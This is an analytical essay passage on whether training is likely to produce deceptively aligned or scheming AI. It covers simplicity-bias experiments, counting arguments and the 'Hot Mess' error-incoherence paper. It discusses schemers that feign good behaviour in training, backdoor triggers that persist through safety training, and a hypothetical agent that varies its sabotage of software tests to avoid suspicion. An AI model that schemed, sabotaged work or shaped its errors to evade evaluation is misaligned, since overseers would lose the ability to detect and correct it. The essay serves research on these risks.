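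One reader doubted that the change would be small, because a model can only have long-term goals if it can plan that far ahead, and some proxies make sense only at a particular moment, such as starting to wrap up an answer. The reader also questioned whether the gap would open at all. If a model's goals and knowledge use the same internal concepts, the goals should improve along with the knowledge.

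#### If only simplicity matters

For the case of low path dependence, Hubinger divided a model into a world model, an optimization procedure and an objective. Internally aligned, corrigibly aligned and deceptive models all need about the same world model and procedure, so their descriptions can differ in length only because of the objective. An internally aligned model needs a full description of the intended goal, and a corrigibly aligned one needs an exact pointer to it. A deceptive model needs only the simplest possible long-term goal, such as collecting coins. As the intended goal becomes more complicated, the aligned models' descriptions get longer but the deceptive model's does not, so Hubinger concluded that deception would eventually be the simplest option.

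The same reader replied that every class must represent the training objective. A deceptive model can't behave perfectly in training unless its world model includes what the developers want, in a form it can use for planning. An internally aligned model could use that same representation as its objective, without a second copy. Hubinger's talk contains a partial answer, which is that a deceptive model can work out what the developers want while it runs, so its weights don't have to store the result, but an aligned model could do the same.

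The objection is strong because it reduces the comparison to two short descriptions, and the difference in their lengths need not grow with the complexity of human values. It doesn't show that aligned models are simpler, since a reference to exactly the right concept may still take more bits than "coins, forever".

The size of the difference matters, as Hubinger said. If each extra bit of description halves a model's probability, a description ten bits shorter makes the deceptive model about 1,000 times as likely as the aligned one. He thought developers could overcome a gap of ten bits fairly easily, but that a gap of 10,000 bits might force them to redesign training. He did not know which was closer to the truth.

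In the comments, Hubinger guessed that reinforcement learning in complex environments had a 90 percent chance of eventually producing deceptive alignment if developers kept scaling it up indefinitely. His guess for language-model pretraining was 70 percent. He asked readers not to take these numbers too seriously. The lower figure fits his view that predicting text is a simple objective, which a model might learn directly.

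### What experiments show about the bias

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether the simplicity bias comes from gradient descent or from the networks themselves. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, uses a small random batch of examples at each step.) They trained between 10,000 and a million copies of each network from different random starting weights, until each copy fitted its training data exactly. They counted how often the copies gave each set of labels to the test examples. Then they estimated how often randomly chosen weights that also fitted the training data would produce the same labels.

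The two sets of frequencies agreed well, and both were much higher for simple solutions with few errors. The paper concludes that the bias comes mainly from how weights translate into behaviour, and only secondarily from gradient descent. But all the tasks had just two classes, and the estimates for random weights used an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, drew random weights for actual networks until they fitted the training data. This is so slow that it works only with tiny training sets, such as 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the poorly chosen starting weights of an earlier study, gradient descent reached 83.6 percent accuracy on new images and random sampling 82.8 percent. With standard starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3 percent, while the accuracy of random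 sampling hardly changed. Making the networks wider improved results with gradient descent but not with random sampling, and making them deeper worsened results with both.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof for matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network that reconstructs a table of numbers from partial measurements. The proof shows that random sampling becomes no better than ignoring the data as the network gets wider, but becomes perfect as it gets deeper. The depth result is the opposite of what Peleg and Hein found in their experiments.

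So whether a larger network has a stronger bias towards good solutions depends on how it is larger and how developers train it. These results also weaken the case for low path dependence, but they don't establish high path dependence, because a bias that comes from gradient descent could still lead every run to the same solution.

Some evidence does link size with simplicity in models closer to current ones. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) reports that pretrained language models prefer simple strings of binary digits more strongly than untrained ones do, and that bigger and better models prefer them more strongly still. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) finds a similar effect of size in models that forecast sequences of numbers. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that bigger networks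 are in general more strongly biased towards simple fits. But a pretrained model may have learned its preference from its data, and a preference for simple outputs is weak evidence about whether its internal goals are simple.

The training data also help determine which solution counts as simple. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) studied language models that could learn either of two rules for English grammar, one based on word order and the other on the hierarchical structure of sentences. Features of the training data determined which rule the models' simplicity bias favoured.

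### How strong the bias has to be

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) directly varied the strength of the bias towards simple functions. Their networks learned functions that turn seven binary digits into one. There are 128 possible inputs, and the networks trained on 64 of them, which leaves about 2 × 10¹⁹ ways to label the rest. They measured a function's complexity by the compressed length of its list of 128 outputs. With one type of network, larger random starting weights weakened the bias.

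The networks with the stronger bias predicted simple functions much better than those with the weaker bias, and neither did well on very complicated ones. Even with the weaker bias, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. That bias was still too weak to prevent overfitting, because the number of possible functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity and a preference for simplicity has to offset that growth.

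At least for small problems without label errors, the same experiments support a prediction that Hubinger made after his talk. He expected double descent to disappear if models became available in order of simplicity, because the first one to fit the data would then also generalize best. Mingard and colleagues allowed only functions up to a maximum complexity, and error was lowest when that maximum equalled the complexity of the true function, which is about where an exact fit first became possible.

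The experiments don't show that simplicity favours deception. They measure the complexity of a network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs. An aligned model and a deceptive one would give the same outputs throughout training, so on those inputs they are equally simple by this measure. Any difference in simplicity would have to come from their behaviour on other inputs or from their internal workings.

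### When a simpler solution beats a better one

Hubinger compared models that fit their training equally well. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) consider a case in which the aligned solution fits better but may still not be selected. They use singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many parameter settings can produce the same behaviour.

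Suppose u is a simple but misaligned solution and v is a more complicated, aligned one. Write ℓ for a solution's average loss on n training examples, and λ for its local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity that is lower when a broader region of nearby settings does almost as well. For large n, leaving out smaller terms:

log(probability near u / probability near v) = [λ(v) − λ(u)]·log n − [ℓ(u) − ℓ(v)]·n

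The advantage of simplicity grows with log n and the advantage of accuracy grows with n, so accuracy wins in the end. Until then the simple solution is more probable, as long as:

n / log n < [λ(v) − λ(u)] / [ℓ(u) − ℓ(v)]

For example, if the coefficients differ by 50 and the losses by 0.01, the misaligned solution is more probable up to about 54,500 examples. If the losses differ by only 0.001, that limit rises to about 671,000. A small difference in loss is plausible when a shortcut gives the intended behaviour on nearly all training inputs.

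If the two solutions fit equally well, they differ only in the log n term, so the preference for the simpler one grows with more data. Within this theory, Hubinger was right that more data doesn't remove the inductive bias between such models. The formula doesn't determine whether a deceptive model would have a lower coefficient than an aligned one.

The theory describes Bayesian inference, and gradient descent may behave differently. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which small transformers, the type of network behind language models, learned to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. During training they first approached a simpler general solution and later settled on a more complex one that relied on memorising. The formula would predict this order if further training had the same effect as more data, but the evidence comes from small models on one task.

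### What depends on double descent

Double descent is the main support for the 2019 claim that larger models are simpler. The broader claim that inductive bias still matters in large models doesn't depend on double descent, because it applies whenever several solutions fit the training data about equally well. Singular learning theory supports this broader claim without reference to the interpolation threshold.

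*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) uses double descent only once, to dismiss a possible defence against deception. A deceptive model has to work out that good behaviour serves its goal, which takes extra computation, so training that favoured fast models would disfavour deceptive ones. Hubinger argues that models favoured this way would predict badly, citing translation experiments in which the smallest network that could fit the training data had the worst test error.

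This evidence is weak because well-chosen weight decay can remove the peak. The number of parameters is also an imperfect measure of how much computation a model uses. Hubinger's other reason, that developers build larger models because the extra computation improves performance, is stronger. But as one reader noted, computation costs money, so developers still have reason to prefer the faster of two equally capable models.

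The interpolation threshold doesn't come up in the rest of the 2022 argument. The story about proxies turning into long-term goals depends on the order in which a model learns things, and the comparison of objectives depends on how a network represents what its developers want. Measuring test error at different model sizes can't settle either question.

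## Does the failure of the overfitting prediction refute the case for scheming?

Many people once expected large networks to overfit because most of the functions that fit a training set give wrong answers on new data. Some people argue for scheming in the same way, saying that most of the goals that would lead a model to perform well in training would also lead it to scheme. The failure of the overfitting prediction refutes the simplest version of this argument, which treats every possible goal as equally likely. It doesn't show that scheming is unlikely, because a scheming model would also do well on test data.

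### Carlsmith's counting argument

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith uses "schemer" for a deceptively aligned model that seeks high reward in training to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Such a model has to know that it is in training and care about what happens after the current training episode. Carlsmith also assumes that the model makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, and he warns that this assumption is not innocuous.

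Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during each episode. A model that does well without scheming must want something specific: coins in this episode, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over all future time, because any of these goals could give it a reason to collect coins now. There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers among the models that get high reward, so other things equal, training should produce a schemer. Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument.

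Carlsmith doesn't fully accept the counting argument for scheming. He points out that almost every arrangement of car parts fails to make a car, yet factories build cars because they don't arrange the parts at random. In a toy calculation with made-up numbers, he supposes there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every other goal that earns high reward. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 extra steps are enough to offset that ratio, and a very large training run may have more than a million steps. The extra steps help only if schemers do worse on something that affects training. Carlsmith thinks they plausibly would, because scheming takes additional reasoning.

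Carlsmith finds the "hazy" counting argument more persuasive. A model could become a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think that training avoids schemers. The number of goals that would lead to a given behavior still matters in this version. For example, a model might behave well in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, but Carlsmith gives that possibility little weight because only one peculiar goal leads to it. He calls the hazy argument "unprincipled and informal", and he wonders whether he takes it seriously partly because the people around him do.

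Even so, Carlsmith concludes in *Summing up "Scheming AIs" (Section 5)* that much of the case for scheming depends on this argument in one form or another. He estimated a chance of about 25 percent that ordinary training methods would turn a sufficiently capable, goal-directed model into a schemer, though he says the number came from his gut.

### The same argument about overfitting

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) parodies the counting argument for scheming. A network that generalizes must compute a fairly specific function, while a network that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. There are therefore "more" overfitting networks, so other things equal, training should produce one. Since trained networks usually generalize, Belrose and Pope conclude that this form of argument is unsound.

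Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible pairs, and the sums take 19,999 values, from 0 to 19,998. A function in this setting is a complete table that assigns one of those values to every pair. The training set has 992 problems, which leaves 99,999,008 pairs open:

all functions: 19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 10^430,100,828

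functions that fit the training set: 19,999^99,999,008 ≈ 10^430,096,561

A function drawn at random from the second group would get a new problem right about once in 19,999 tries. Belrose and Pope found that the share of these functions with more than 50 percent test accuracy was too small for their software to compute. Calculated with logarithms, it is roughly one in 10^185,000,000. If training drew functions at random, we would never see a network learn addition from 992 examples, but networks do generalize on this task.

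The count also suggests that wider networks should generalize worse, because they can represent more functions. Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalize better, and never worse, when developers scale the starting weights and learning rate to match the width.

One possible explanation is that networks can't represent the bad functions. Writing out a typical addition table would take about 179 megabytes, more than a small network can hold. To test this explanation, Belrose and Pope turn to an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained a network to sort inputs into two classes. In some runs, they added a term to the loss that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of examples. These networks classified the training data almost perfectly but got less than 53 percent of the test data right, where guessing would get 50 percent. Ordinary training reached 98.5 percent,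 even though its weights passed close to many of the bad solutions.

Goldstein's result shows that the bad solutions exist and that ordinary training avoids them, so the inductive bias must be strong. It also shows that training can overcome this bias if it rewards something different.

### What counts as one possibility?

Belrose and Pope trace both counting arguments to the principle of indifference, the rule that someone with no reason to favour any outcome should give all outcomes the same probability. The rule works for dice because manufacturers design them to land on each face equally often. But applying it to the angles at which a die might come to rest would imply that dice often end up balanced on a corner.

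The answer also depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Treating "it happens" and "it doesn't" as equally likely gives every event a probability of one half. A puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand asks for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning here until someone specifies how the chord is drawn. The probability is 1/3 if the chord joins two random points on the circumference, 1/2 if it crosses a random radius at right angles at a random distance from the centre, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point in the circle.

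The counting argument for scheming has the same problem, because the probability it gives depends on what we count. A schemer is almost certain if we treat every goal as equally likely, but the probability falls to one in four if we instead give equal weight to the four kinds of model that Carlsmith compares: schemers, models with the intended goal, models whose goal is reward itself, and models whose goal merely coincides with the intended one in training.

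Carlsmith makes a similar point by imagining that Bob ate out in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Counting restaurants gives a 91 percent chance that Bob ate Chinese food, while counting cuisines gives 33 percent. The number of restaurants matters less if Bob may have a strong preference among cuisines. But Carlsmith thinks it would be strange to ignore the number altogether and be confident that Bob did not eat Chinese food.

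He also asks what should replace indifference. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer and there are no clues, almost everyone would give each resident a probability of around 0.1 percent, even though the town, unlike a die, wasn't designed to make the outcomes equally likely. Belrose and Pope don't explain in general how to assign probabilities in such cases. Their objection is therefore stronger against precise numbers derived from counting than against taking scheming seriously at all.

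When the dispute resumed online in May 2026, one critic of counting arguments compared them to the Mercator map, on which Greenland looks nearly as large as Africa. The critic argued that counting goals reduces a complicated mind to one feature, which can distort proportions as badly as the map does. A defender replied that friendly goals would be rare under almost any reasonable way of counting. The critic answered that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution has produced many intelligent animals with legs. Still, the critic accepted that counting provides some evidence, which is more than Belrose and Pope allow. Both sides eventually agreed that the main task is to find out how training changes the odds.

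### Does an AI have a goal that one could count?

The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed keeping the principle of indifference but applying it only to the most basic variables, the ones that explain the others. If an AI's goal explains its behaviour, one could then spread probability evenly over goals but not over functions from inputs to outputs. The parody about overfitting would fail, and the argument about scheming could survive.

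Belrose and Pope try to rule out this route by denying that goals are basic. They think a network learns many habits that different situations activate, and that people may later summarise these habits as a goal. They don't expect training to produce a separate "goal slot" whose contents one could swap while the rest of the network kept working. Such a design would be inefficient, since the network would have to keep information useful only for goals it didn't have.

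They add that even an explicit internal objective need not become the goal of the whole system. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes operation plans, a classifier estimates each plan's risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimated risk. With enough proposals, the system would find plans that exploit errors in the classifier, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. It would not start blackmailing the hospital to prevent lawsuits. The example is convincing for a classifier trained on old medical plans, but less informative about a system that predicts the real consequences of its actions and is rewarded for the results.

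Belrose and Pope also discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that natural selection can't determine whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots, because snapping at either catches the same flies. They answer that this doesn't matter as long as the frog behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet. But a schemer would behave badly only in situations that training didn't include, such as a real chance to escape. One reader of the essay pointed out that humans' evolved drives once led them to have many children but no longer do in countries such as South Korea, where the fertility rate had fallen to 0.78 children per woman.

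Carlsmith replied that people often act on explicit goals. For example, someone buys a plane ticket because they want to be in New York and believe the ticket will get them there. An AI that planned this way would have a goal in the sense that scheming requires, even if the goal were not stored in a separate slot. He had written in his report that he expected goals to be "messy", and he granted that scheming becomes a much stranger hypothesis if AIs have goals only in a loose sense. Belrose and Pope said they had not meant to deny that some AIs will have goals. Their discussion of goals was a fallback for readers who still accepted some form of indifference.

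### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger agreed that one can't soundly count functions, as the parody does, but said that his own arguments had always been about algorithms. Many different algorithms, he said, can compute the same function.

Another reader illustrated the difference with a file of one megabyte, or 8 million bits. One program stores its training data in a table that takes up half the file. The other 4 million bits don't affect its behaviour on the training data, so it has 2^4,000,000 versions. A second program uses a simple rule that takes up one kilobyte, which leaves 7,992,000 bits free, so it has 2^7,992,000 versions. Because the simple rule has so many more versions, a random choice among the programs that fit the data would almost certainly generalize. Counting programs therefore favours short descriptions and correctly predicts that networks generalize.

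Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, applied this idea to goals in a comment on the essay. The phrase "the goal is" is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness". If a program leaves the goal open, whatever bits happen to come next serve as the goal, and a schemer can work with nearly any goal.

A simplified calculation shows what the comparison depends on. Suppose a program has N bits, of which K provide abilities that every successful model needs. An aligned program needs G further bits to specify the intended goal. A scheming program needs D further bits for the reasoning that leads from its own goal to good behaviour in training, and its goal can be anything:

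aligned programs: 2^(N − K − G)

scheming programs: 2^(N − K − D)

Schemers outnumber aligned programs only if D is smaller than G. The number of possible goals doesn't affect this comparison. Programs with a particular 20-bit goal are rarer by a factor of 2²⁰, but there are 2²⁰ goals of that length, so the two effects cancel. If only one goal in 1,000 would motivate scheming, D must be about 10 bits smaller than G for schemers to outnumber aligned programs.

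Nobody has measured either quantity. Carlsmith assumes that a large model has at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. If the intended goal is one of them and all are equally easy for the model to use, picking it out takes only about 13 bits. Schemers are then more common only if their additional reasoning takes fewer bits than that. If no concept in the model exactly matches the intended goal, picking out the goal could take many more bits.

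Before writing the essay with Belrose, Pope had argued that D is the larger number. He imagined an image generator that first draws a llama internally, deletes it and then draws what the user asked for. There are many possible llamas, but such generators are still rarer than direct ones, because the weights that draw the llama can't take arbitrary values. Hubinger answered that a schemer's reasoning, unlike the llama, is useful. It lets the model work out what good behaviour is, whereas a model that simply wants to do well in training would have to store a specification of it. They disagree about D and G, and the performance of existing networks on addition problems doesn't resolve that disagreement.

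Belrose's main objection was that gradient descent adjusts the weights of a network of fixed size and structure, rather than searching through programs of varying length. On this view, the relevant quantity is the share of weight settings that lead to scheming, measured under the distribution developers use to choose the starting weights. Hubinger said he would be happy to count weight settings, but that nobody understands them well enough to do it effectively.

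Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who had read a draft of the essay, made this the main point of a March 2024 memo. He concluded that the prominent counting arguments provide almost no evidence that pretraining followed by light post-training will produce schemers. Repairing them would require estimating how much of the space of weights leads to scheming, which is much harder than counting functions. Turner also doubted that Hubinger's arguments could have been about weight settings from the start, because Hubinger thought nobody could count them.

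Even an exact count would be at best a rough guide to what training produces, because Peleg and Hein found that gradient descent can generalize much better than random sampling.

Turner didn't claim that alignment is easy, and he excluded from his conclusion systems that developers deliberately train to act as autonomous agents. Developers now routinely train such agents, so his conclusion covers less of current practice than it did in 2024. He thought people should still test pretrained models for scheming, and he supported strong countermeasures if anyone observed a model seeking power on its own. But he didn't want lawmakers to treat scheming as probable because of a counting argument.

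### What test accuracy reveals about motives

An overfitting network predicts held-back data badly, so developers can measure the problem and try something else. A capable schemer, however, would answer held-back questions correctly for the same reason it answered the training questions correctly. Low test error is therefore strong evidence against overfitting but almost no direct evidence against scheming. If schemers and aligned models are equally likely to score well, a high score does not change the odds between them.

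In a related point about the parody, Byrnes argued that most functions that fit 992 addition problems fail on the next one, but a schemer with almost any goal could pass every test in training if it can plan well enough. He agreed that counting arguments provide negligible evidence of danger from models that can't plan this well. Wrong goals in these models tend to cause visible mistakes, such as when a game-playing agent ran to the right instead of going for a coin, and developers can correct these mistakes with more varied training.

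Several readers also questioned the essay's claim that deep learning is "strongly biased toward networks that generalize the way humans want". Part of deep learning's success at generalizing comes from trial and error, since developers change the data or the design when a network generalizes badly. Zhang and Bengio's experiments support both the claim and the objection. Their Inception network did well without explicit regularization, but a plain network of similar size did far worse, so people had to find a suitable design. Developers have much less feedback of this kind about scheming.

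Carlsmith accepted that his way of reasoning would have given overfitting substantial weight before the evidence came in, and he thought that would have been reasonable. He extended the story about Bob to explain why the later evidence didn't settle the question of scheming. Suppose Bob's city has 1,000 cinemas and 100 golf courses, and Bob turns out to have played golf. Someone counting venues would have wrongly guessed that he went to the cinema, but we learn little from that mistake about where he ate.

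Networks' success at generalizing could still count against scheming indirectly, if whatever makes them generalize also makes them avoid scheming. Carlsmith asked what this common cause might be. It can't simply be a tendency to behave the same way on training and test data, because a schemer pursues the same goal on both. If the cause is simplicity, the question is again whether a schemer's goal and reasoning are simpler than an aligned model's.

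Belrose and Pope briefly suggest two other candidates. The first is that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of hidden reasoning hard to learn. The second is that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. Both suggestions concern what training favours, so they bear on scheming more directly than the parody does.

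The evidence on sharp changes in behaviour is mixed. Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave badly when a particular cue appeared in the prompt. Later safety training removed this behaviour from small models but not from large ones, so large networks can learn such behaviour and keep it. But as Turner pointed out, the researchers trained it in on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would produce it.

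Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less." Discrediting one argument for scheming doesn't justify such a low number, and Carlsmith noted that the essay left out two other arguments, which depend on the order in which a model learns things. To get from Carlsmith's 25 percent to 0.1 percent, someone would need evidence about 333 times as likely from a model that doesn't scheme as from one that does. Good answers to familiar kinds of questions can't provide that evidence, since both models would give them.

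## Can bias and variance tell us how advanced AI will fail?

A model can repeat a mistake without having a wrong goal, and it can pursue a wrong goal in a different way each time, so the consistency of its errors is weak evidence about its goals. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits language models' errors into bias, which is consistent across attempts, and variance, which is not. It treats bias as a sign of a wrong goal and variance as a sign of confusion. The paper finds that errors vary more between attempts when models reason for longer, and concludes that failures of advanced AI will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. The measurements are useful, but they give this conclusion very little support.

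### One model, sampled many times

Classical variance comes from retraining a model, but Hägele and colleagues keep one trained model and give it the same question many times. The answers differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random and, on some tests, because the researchers change the worked examples in the prompt. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. The main measure adds up both over all the questions:

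error-incoherence = total variance / total error, where error = bias² + variance

A value of 0 means the model gives the same answer every time, so all its errors are consistent. A value near 1 means nearly all the error comes from differences between attempts.

Suppose two training runs produce models that each consistently pursue a different wrong goal. In classical statistics, the difference between the models is variance, but under the new measure each model has only bias. Classical results about variance, such as its peak near the interpolation threshold, therefore don't carry over to the new measure.

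To see what the measure captures, suppose two models each answer ten multiple-choice questions 30 times, with four options per question. The steady model always answers eight questions correctly, and on each of the other two it picks the same wrong option every time. On every question, the erratic model picks the right option 24 times and each of the three wrong options twice. Both models are wrong 20 percent of the time.

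The Brier score, one of the error measures in the paper, represents an answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. It adds up the squared differences from the correct answer, so a right answer scores 0 and a wrong one scores 2. Both models have an average error of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The erratic model's average answer to each question is 0.8 for the right option and 1/15 for each wrong one, which gives:

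bias² = (1 − 0.8)² + 3 × (1/15)² ≈ 0.053

variance = 0.4 − 0.053 ≈ 0.347

| Model | Error rate | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 20% | 0.400 | 0 | 0% |
| Erratic | 20% | 0.053 | 0.347 | 87% |

A majority vote over the 30 attempts would raise the erratic model's score to 100 percent and leave the steady model at 80 percent. The calculation doesn't show why the steady model fails its two questions. The model may have learned two false facts, or it may be answering wrongly on purpose.

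### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues tested leading reasoning models of summer 2025: Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open-weight Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tests included GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench (repairing real software) and questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its goals. Each model answered each question at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, it answered three times with each of ten sets of worked examples. In the main results for the Anthropic and OpenAI models, the researchers asked for a probability for every option, so a model could divide the probability among several options instead of guessing one.

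The researchers sorted the questions by average reasoning length and divided them into equal groups. Across the tests, error-incoherence was higher where the models reasoned longer or, on SWE-bench, took more actions. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of all sizes showed almost the same rise, although the larger ones answered more questions correctly. On one safety question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt. They chose that question because its answers were among the most variable.

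Models tend to reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain why their errors are less consistent when they reason longer. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

This comparison rules out differences in difficulty between questions, but other explanations remain. One critic suggested that longer arguments can make more of the options look plausible. The pattern would then come from the questions and appear in anyone who answered them. A model may also reason for longer because it is already confused, so length could be a symptom of erratic behaviour rather than its cause.

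Another result in the paper supports this doubt. When the researchers raised the models' reasoning budgets, a setting that makes them think for longer, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If length itself made errors erratic, we would expect incoherence to rise. But the developers haven't published how these settings work, and the settings may change more than length.

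### Larger models

The results for model size are less clear. On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions and rose on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but error-incoherence in Meta's Llama 3 models did not rise with size on the hardest questions.

Error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose a larger model cuts bias² from 0.10 to 0.02 and variance from 0.10 to 0.05. Total error drops from 0.20 to 0.07, but error-incoherence rises from 50 to 71 percent. On the hardest questions, Qwen3's variance fell more slowly than its bias, as in this example.

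The paper's abstract emphasises that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five difficulty groups. A co-author of the paper replied that the answer depends on how one weighs the experiments, because two of the three kinds of evidence showed a clear rise in incoherence with size. Those two were an artificial task and a survey, both weaker evidence about language models than the mixed results from the models themselves.

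In the artificial task, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Each model then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers interpret this as a sign that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably.

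RobertM replied that the small models' bias came from a lack of ability, not a different aim. The paper's description supports this, since the small models lost the correct path after a while and got stuck. Falling bias in this task may therefore show only that larger models are more skilled. "Variance" also has a different meaning here. The models always chose the most probable token, so their end points differed only because their starting points did.

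The survey comes from *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a 2023 blog post by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who later co-authored the paper. Four people drew up a list of 60 AI models, organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and another six ranked it by coherence, meaning how well each entity's behaviour fits a single consistent set of goals. None of them knew the hypothesis. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

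Eleven people's impressions are weak evidence, and the survey's notion of coherence may have little to do with danger. One participant in the online discussion thought Google is probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it is much more capable. RobertM likewise objected that this kind of coherence is unrelated to the ability to cause harm.

### From erratic errors to motives

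Future models could have dangerous goals even if their errors are mostly variance. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can be high even when a model hardly ever fails. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all its error is variance, but it is extremely reliable, and RobertM sees no reason to infer that it won't pursue harmful goals coherently.

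The co-author answered that such a model would still be less worrying than one with mostly bias, because any unintended goals would differ between copies of the model and over time. This is a fair point about plans that need many copies to cooperate, but it is weaker for a single agent on a long task. The measure compares the outcomes of separate attempts and doesn't show whether the actions within one attempt served a consistent purpose. An agent could pursue one harmful goal throughout a task while another copy pursued a different one.

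Varied outcomes can also serve a fixed goal. Suppose an agent wants to sabotage a program with ten automatic tests, and it breaks a different one on each attempt to avoid suspicion. Each test then passes 90 percent of the time. By the formula Hägele and colleagues use for SWE-bench, bias² is 0.1² = 0.01 and variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so error-incoherence is 90 percent, even though the agent's goal never changes. Another participant in the discussion noted that the best strategy in many games is partly random, so an excellent player would also look incoherent by this measure.

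Rare, consistent errors can also have little effect on error-incoherence, and a schemer might make this kind of error. Suppose a model errs at random on 5 percent of four-option questions, spreading its mistakes evenly over the wrong options. Its error-incoherence is 96.7 percent. If it also gives a deliberately harmful answer every time to one question in 10,000, its error-incoherence falls only to 96.5 percent, and if the test doesn't include such a question, the measured value doesn't change at all.

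RobertM therefore complained that the paper "basically assumes away the possibility of deceptive schemers". The co-author disagreed, arguing that a schemer consistently brings about an outcome nobody wanted, which the framework counts as bias. This is true once the schemer stops pretending, but the measurements come from tests, where a competent schemer would behave well apart from ordinary mistakes.

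Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect erratic failures. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that each state leads to the next by some rule, and systems that optimize a fixed objective are a vanishingly small share of all possible dynamical systems. This argument resembles the counting argument for scheming, though it is meant to reassure, and it has the same weakness. RobertM quotes a rebuttal by the AI model Claude Opus 4.5: systems that write grammatical English are just as rare, yet training produces them.

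The co-author accepted the rebuttal and said it illustrated the intended point, that any useful property takes work to train. RobertM noted that AI companies are already doing that work because they want systems that can solve hard problems over long periods. The co-author replied that this effort reduces total error without favouring bias or variance, so the remaining errors could still be mostly variance. That is possible, but the count of dynamical systems doesn't show that it is likely.

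Another reader gave the best defence of the paper. Many arguments for alarm assume that a model's skills will carry over to new situations better than its intended goals do. If so, a capable model with a wrong goal should usually fail in the same way each time, because it can pursue that goal competently. Mostly erratic failures would then count against the assumption. The same reader thought a well-calibrated summary would call the results "extremely weak evidence" that very capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming. This seems about right, because the argument explains why the results favour that conclusion but gives hardly any reason to put weight on them.

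### The narrower claim

The researchers accepted some of the criticism. One co-author wrote that the word "coherence" had caused much of the confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The experiments had not covered how few errors a model makes or whether the errors within a single transcript fit together, which are two other kinds of coherence that matter for safety. The revised paper, from April 2026, uses the term "error-incoherence". In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. They also acknowledge that the method needs well-defined targets, such as correct answers or software tests, which limits what it can measure about hidden objectives.

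Hägele and colleagues still predict that advanced AI is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently, except when developers reward that goal by mistake. In their tests, the target was what people actually wanted. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model will pursue it more reliably, and the remaining error will be mostly bias. The researchers therefore want relatively more research on reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways that its developers did not intend.

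### What repeated sampling is good for

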